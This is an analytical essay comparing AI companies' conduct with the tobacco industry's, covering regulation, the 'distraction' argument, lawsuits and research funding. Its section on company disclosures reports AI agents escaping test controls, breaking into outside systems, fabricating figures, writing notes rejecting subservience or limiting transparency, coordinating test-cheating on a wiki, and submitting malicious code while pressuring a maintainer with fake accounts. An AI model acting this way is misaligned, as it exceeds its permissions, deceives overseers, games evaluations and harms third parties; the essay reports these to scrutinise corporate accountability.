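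The next dispute in California will probably be about limits on AI development itself. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Slowing a whole industry could cost far more than making it file reports, so opponents can fairly ask for stronger evidence than SB 53 needed. AI companies hold much of that evidence themselves, in unpublished test results and records of how people use their products. If they tell lawmakers that the case for a speed limit is too weak, lawmakers should ask to see those results and records.

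## Where AI companies depart from the tobacco pattern

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2026 American AI bosses, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic, were calling for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. By contrast, the tobacco executives behind the Frank Statement told smokers that nobody had proved cigarettes dangerous.

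### Warnings of catastrophe as a distraction

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies have replaced doubt with distraction. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, thinks executives talk about machines wiping out civilisation so that discrimination, deepfakes and false information will seem minor, and so that governments will believe only the companies can control what they have built.

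The evidence is mostly about timing. American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 discussed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them then paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

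But OpenAI had released ChatGPT shortly before, in November 2022, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT set off the rush of investment, which led to more worry about where AI was heading. Altman had also called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed and years before anyone drafted the AI Act. Kayser-Bril attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, organised it, and many signatories were university scientists with no AI company to protect.

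AI companies also still use the older replies. When the Raine family sued, OpenAI's answer was about Adam's history and conduct, not superintelligence. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a bill about the kind of catastrophe it had warned of. That opposition is better evidence for Kayser-Bril's argument than the timing is, because someone who sincerely expects a disaster should want rules to prevent it. It isn't conclusive, since a sincere person can still think a particular bill is badly written.

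Kayser-Bril offers no internal documents and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than planned it at a secret meeting. That would be opportunistic, but it would fall short of manufacturing doubt.

*Examining Popular Arguments* doubts several of the causal steps in the distraction argument, but accepts that a warning could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms. A company that responded to a child's death by warning about AI in 2040 would fit that description well.

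### Do the warnings make people care less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The two political scientists recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

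One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, those who read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The P values below are adjusted for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran, and a value under 0.05 is usually considered convincing.

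| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

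The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably reduce worry about present harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it.

The drop of 0.42 points in the second study narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But the third study was larger and found a small rise. Its P value implies that the result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. If catastrophe headlines do make present harms seem less important to Americans, the effect is probably small.

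A bigger problem is that rating risks doesn't require people to choose between them. Someone can give both extinction and biased hiring software 9 out of 10, but a committee has limited time, and the hours it spends on one can't go to the other. The participants were also members of the public who read a few headlines once, whereas lawmakers hear from lobbyists for months and rely on them for some of what they know. Kayser-Bril's accusation is mainly about politicians, whom the experiments weren't designed to study.

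*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. Hoes was also careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes much further and says, based on her study, that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

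Researchers could test whether the warnings distracted lawmakers by counting the hearings, bills and grants devoted to each kind of harm before and after the warnings spread, preferably in several countries. At least some politicians weren't distracted. Lofgren, for example, opposed SB 1047 partly because she wanted the legislature to concentrate on discrimination and misinformation.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who come from campaign groups, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction warnings would be a weak way for AI executives to distract the public from those subjects.

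### Companies that report their own models' misconduct

AI companies have also published embarrassing details about their products. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped its controls and broken into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models reached a limited amount of private data. Six more reports followed on 16 September, along with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means an AI system pursues aims its makers or users didn't intend.

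*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an unreleased model that left notes telling itself to feel "no obligation to be subservient" to users. OpenAI found 27 such notes. Another model told its future self to be transparent "only if asked". A third searched public websites for leaked passwords, failed to get the earnings figures it was looking for, and made them up.

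*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case under the new rules. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, though complex cases can take longer. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company's own security controls had been partly to blame, and that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". A comparable statement from a cigarette maker in 1954 would have been that it didn't know how to make smoking safe enough to keep expanding sales.

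Anthropic looked harder for bad news. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's testing partner had meant to keep the models off the internet but had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic announced three of the cases in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

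Finding all four known incidents again is only moderately reassuring, because a wider search that misses one incident in five would still have a 41% chance of finding all four.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) deals with a case that someone else discovered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model did things outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) describes in its parallel report, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says nobody suffered real-world harm.

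AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards, so Anthropic could have blamed only the test. Instead it investigated what the behaviour revealed about the model's alignment. But AISI had already published its first report in August, so Anthropic couldn't have kept the incident secret.

OpenAI's disclosures look less generous given what came before them. For roughly two months in 2026, its agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site, to swap tips on cheating in tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents, and that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that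 its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that does not fully address the allegation about executives.

OpenAI published its framework nine days after Nolan's article, so outside pressure was probably a major reason for it. The framework is also voluntary. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether there were other cases like the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI had refused to answer. The European Commission received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Kayser-Bril thinks the catastrophe warnings helped to weaken this law.

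OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face breach, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits. But it set the terms, limited the review to about a week of events, and gave them only a few days at its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access.

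All of these reports are about AI agents misbehaving, mostly in tests, and a company can be open about one harm while keeping quiet about another. OpenAI's October 2025 figures left out how often ChatGPT fails people in distress, and an account of agents on a German wiki doesn't supply that information. A story about a model that outwits its makers can also advertise how capable the model is, which no report about lung cancer ever did for cigarettes.

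### Could anything count in a company's favour?

It is reasonable to suspect any company that boasts of its responsibility. Tobacco companies presented themselves as guardians of public health, which is tactic 13 in the playbook, and promised in the Frank Statement to cooperate with health officials. A critic could see AI companies' incident reports as a similar pose. But a critic who takes silence as a sign that a company is hiding something, and candour as a sign that it is posing, would accuse the company whatever the evidence was.

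Probability theory rules this out. Suppose, with invented figures, that you think there is a 40% chance that a company is acting in bad faith, and that it is equally likely to disclose an incident or conceal it. If concealment would raise your estimate to 55%, disclosure has to lower it to 25%, because the two have to average out to the 40% you started with:

0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 25% = 40%

Disclosing an incident is very weak evidence of good faith if nearly every company would have disclosed it, perhaps because a journalist was about to. A critic can fairly call OpenAI's framework weak evidence of good faith, but it is evidence of bad faith only if deceptive companies are more likely than honest ones to publish such frameworks.

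One way to tell candour from posing is to check whether a disclosure could harm the company making it. The Frank Statement contained no facts that could have hurt cigarette sales. OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face have already appeared in lawsuits against the company.

Candour helped a company even in the tobacco cases. In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the big cigarette makers, broke with the others by admitting that smoking causes cancer and handing over internal documents. When Judge Kessler ruled against the industry in 2006, she imposed no remedies on Liggett.

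### How a court established what tobacco companies intended

The US government brought that case, *United States v. Philip Morris*, in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. It had to prove that the companies had schemed to defraud people, which is much harder than proving that cigarettes are dangerous or that the companies had been wrong about the danger. After a trial of about nine months, Kessler wrote an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, and an appeals court upheld most of it in 2009.

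Much of the evidence came from comparing the companies' public statements with what their own people wrote privately on the same subject.

| Subject | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | In 1958, three British tobacco scientists toured American companies and laboratories, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused it | For decades afterwards, the companies said that nobody had proved it |
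| Nicotine | In 1963, Yeaman wrote that nicotine is addictive and that his company was in the business of selling it | In 1994, seven chief executives told Congress that they believed it wasn't addictive |
| "Light" cigarettes | Company researchers found that smokers compensated by inhaling more | The companies marketed them as a healthier choice |

Kessler could infer intent because the same contradictions appeared at several companies over several decades, and because she also found that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents. A single document would not have been enough. Yeaman's memo, for example, shows what one lawyer thought in 1963, and the executives of 1994 might never have read it.

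An AI engineer's email expressing worry would be comparable to the tobacco case only if the company had publicly said the opposite and the people responsible for that statement had known about the worry or shared it.

### What juries have found about Meta

Among technology companies, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the record closest to the tobacco pattern. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal research that included a slide saying Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on most other problems, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Meta's point about which girls the figure covered was fair, but the company could have published and explained the research itself.

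In court filings that became public in November 2025, plaintiffs say that Meta and the research firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and that those who did reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and one employee worried that keeping quiet would make Meta like the tobacco companies, which had known that "cigs were bad". Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. That could be true, since people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. Even so, Meta could have published the result and described the flaw, or run a better study.

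Juries began deciding such cases in March 2026. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) puts the social media verdicts at $375 million, nearly all of it from New Mexico, where a jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its apps were for children. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about addictive design. Kayser-Bril notes that the companies' experts had said the evidence was too weak to blame their products. That reply follows the tobacco pattern much more closely than a warning about extinction does.

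The New Mexico verdict is closer to the tobacco ruling, because both were about misleading the public. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, which a company can do without lying to anyone. Juries also don't set out their reasoning as Kessler did, and higher courts can overturn their verdicts. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. That settlement establishes less than either verdict, because companies sometimes pay to avoid a trial whether or not the accusations are true.

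These cases show that a technology company's internal research can persuade a jury. They don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic knew about chatbots.

### What the states allege about OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the state alleges that ChatGPT is unsafe, that it has led some users to kill themselves and that it played a part in mass shootings. Florida's attorney general wants to hold Altman personally liable. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits.

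The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without foundation that its products were safe, Bernard and Hendrix explain. These are allegations that no court has yet decided, but most of them are about things that internal records could confirm or refute:

| What the states allege | Records that could help to settle it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pledged more computing power to safety research than it delivered | Logs of how much each team used |
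| It rated its app as suitable for children of 12 or 13 despite the dangers | What executives knew about young users when they chose the rating |
| It rushed out models without enough safety testing | Test results, release schedules and any objections from staff |
| Its models flatter people in order to keep them coming back | Experiments comparing versions of a model, and what executives wrote about them |

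The eight complaints aren't eight independent pieces of evidence, because the states share the same lawyers and long passages are identical. Some of the accusations are also weaker than they sound. The claim that whistleblowers' warnings should have made OpenAI aware of the dangers is an argument for negligence, and the tobacco ruling required more. A broken promise about computing power might mean that OpenAI lied, or that it changed its plans.

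In private lawsuits, OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death and argued that it couldn't have known what a gunman in Florida was planning. Those arguments are about causation and duty, so they wouldn't answer a charge of making false claims. OpenAI could answer that charge better by pointing to its public disclosures. In August 2025, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it later published estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. A company trying to persuade the public that its product was perfectly safe would be unlikely to disclose either.

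The states could fairly reply that a parent who reads a reassuring page about teen safety may never see a technical post that says something different. To decide who is right, a court would have to determine who read particular statements, what those statements implied, and what OpenAI knew when it made them.

The lawsuits also cite what OpenAI admitted about the Hugging Face breach. If plaintiffs use such admissions as evidence, other companies may admit less unless the law requires them to report incidents.

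### Who pays for research on AI

Tobacco companies also influenced science by paying for it. By 1986 their research council had spent more than $130 million, mostly on work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and had supported nearly 2,600 papers. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) ask whether technology companies' money could similarly influence research about AI.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined whether 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received funding from any of 14 companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. The percentages below leave out professors whose funding couldn't be determined.

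| Professors | Direct funding from the companies | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student grants |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% (77 of 149) | 84% (125 of 148) |
| Those who work on AI | 58% (48 of 83) | 88% (75 of 85) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 58% (19 of 33) | 97% (32 of 33) |

The 97% leaves out 16 of the 49 professors who had written about ethics, because Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't classify them. The true share with any tie could be from 65% to 98%. An internship years earlier counts as a tie. Professors who had written about ethics were no more likely to have received direct funding than those who worked on AI in general, so the table doesn't suggest that companies were singling out ethicists.

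This also doesn't show that money changed anyone's conclusions, and Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that it did. They say they can't prove that technology companies intend to influence academics, because only litigation revealed what the tobacco companies intended. They argue that funding can affect which questions people study even if nobody means it to. If most grants are for making algorithms fairer, few people will study whether to use the algorithms at all.

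"The Grey Hoodie Project" calls its comparison with tobacco "not perfect", because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and because it's easier to attribute a death to smoking than to show what an algorithm did to a society. The paper also says openly that it uses tobacco partly to exploit readers' "negative gut reaction", since academics who saw early versions had insisted that peer review would protect them. Disgust at the tobacco industry is a poor way to judge whether technology companies have done anything wrong. The paper's answer about peer review is good without it, since medical journals had peer review too and industry money still biased medical research.

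Newer figures suggest that academics have become more dependent on industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010.

Researchers who want to study how a leading AI model was trained, or what people say to it, need permission from the company that built it. This gives the company influence even over researchers who refuse its money. Tobacco researchers mostly didn't have this problem, because they could buy cigarettes and test them on mice without the industry's cooperation.

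### Searching several industries' archives at once

If the lawsuits bring out AI companies' internal documents, historians will want to compare them with those of older industries. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a tool that could help. The tool, INDRA, lets researchers search the archives of the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries together and ask questions about the documents they select. The UCSF library alone has about 150 million pages, far more than anyone could read.

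INDRA runs on Anthropic's Claude, so a researcher who uses it to compare Anthropic with Philip Morris is relying on Anthropic's own model. To guard against invented evidence, a separate program that uses no language model checks each quotation against the scanned text, and INDRA labels claims that come from Claude's training instead of the documents. A session can hold about 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) from archives containing roughly 400 billion, so the answers depend heavily on which documents the researcher picks.

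Akselrad and Proctor also warn that corporate files can be deliberately misleading. They use "eavescasting" for memos whose writers expected a court to read them. AI companies' lawyers know how the tobacco cases ended, so a reassuring memo from an AI company may deserve less trust than a tobacco company's memo from 1958, when few executives imagined that outsiders would see their files.

Even a perfect tool for searching INDRA's archives would share the playbooks' main weakness. The archives come largely from companies that somebody had reason to sue, and courts have had much less reason to open the files of companies that answered a false accusation honestly.
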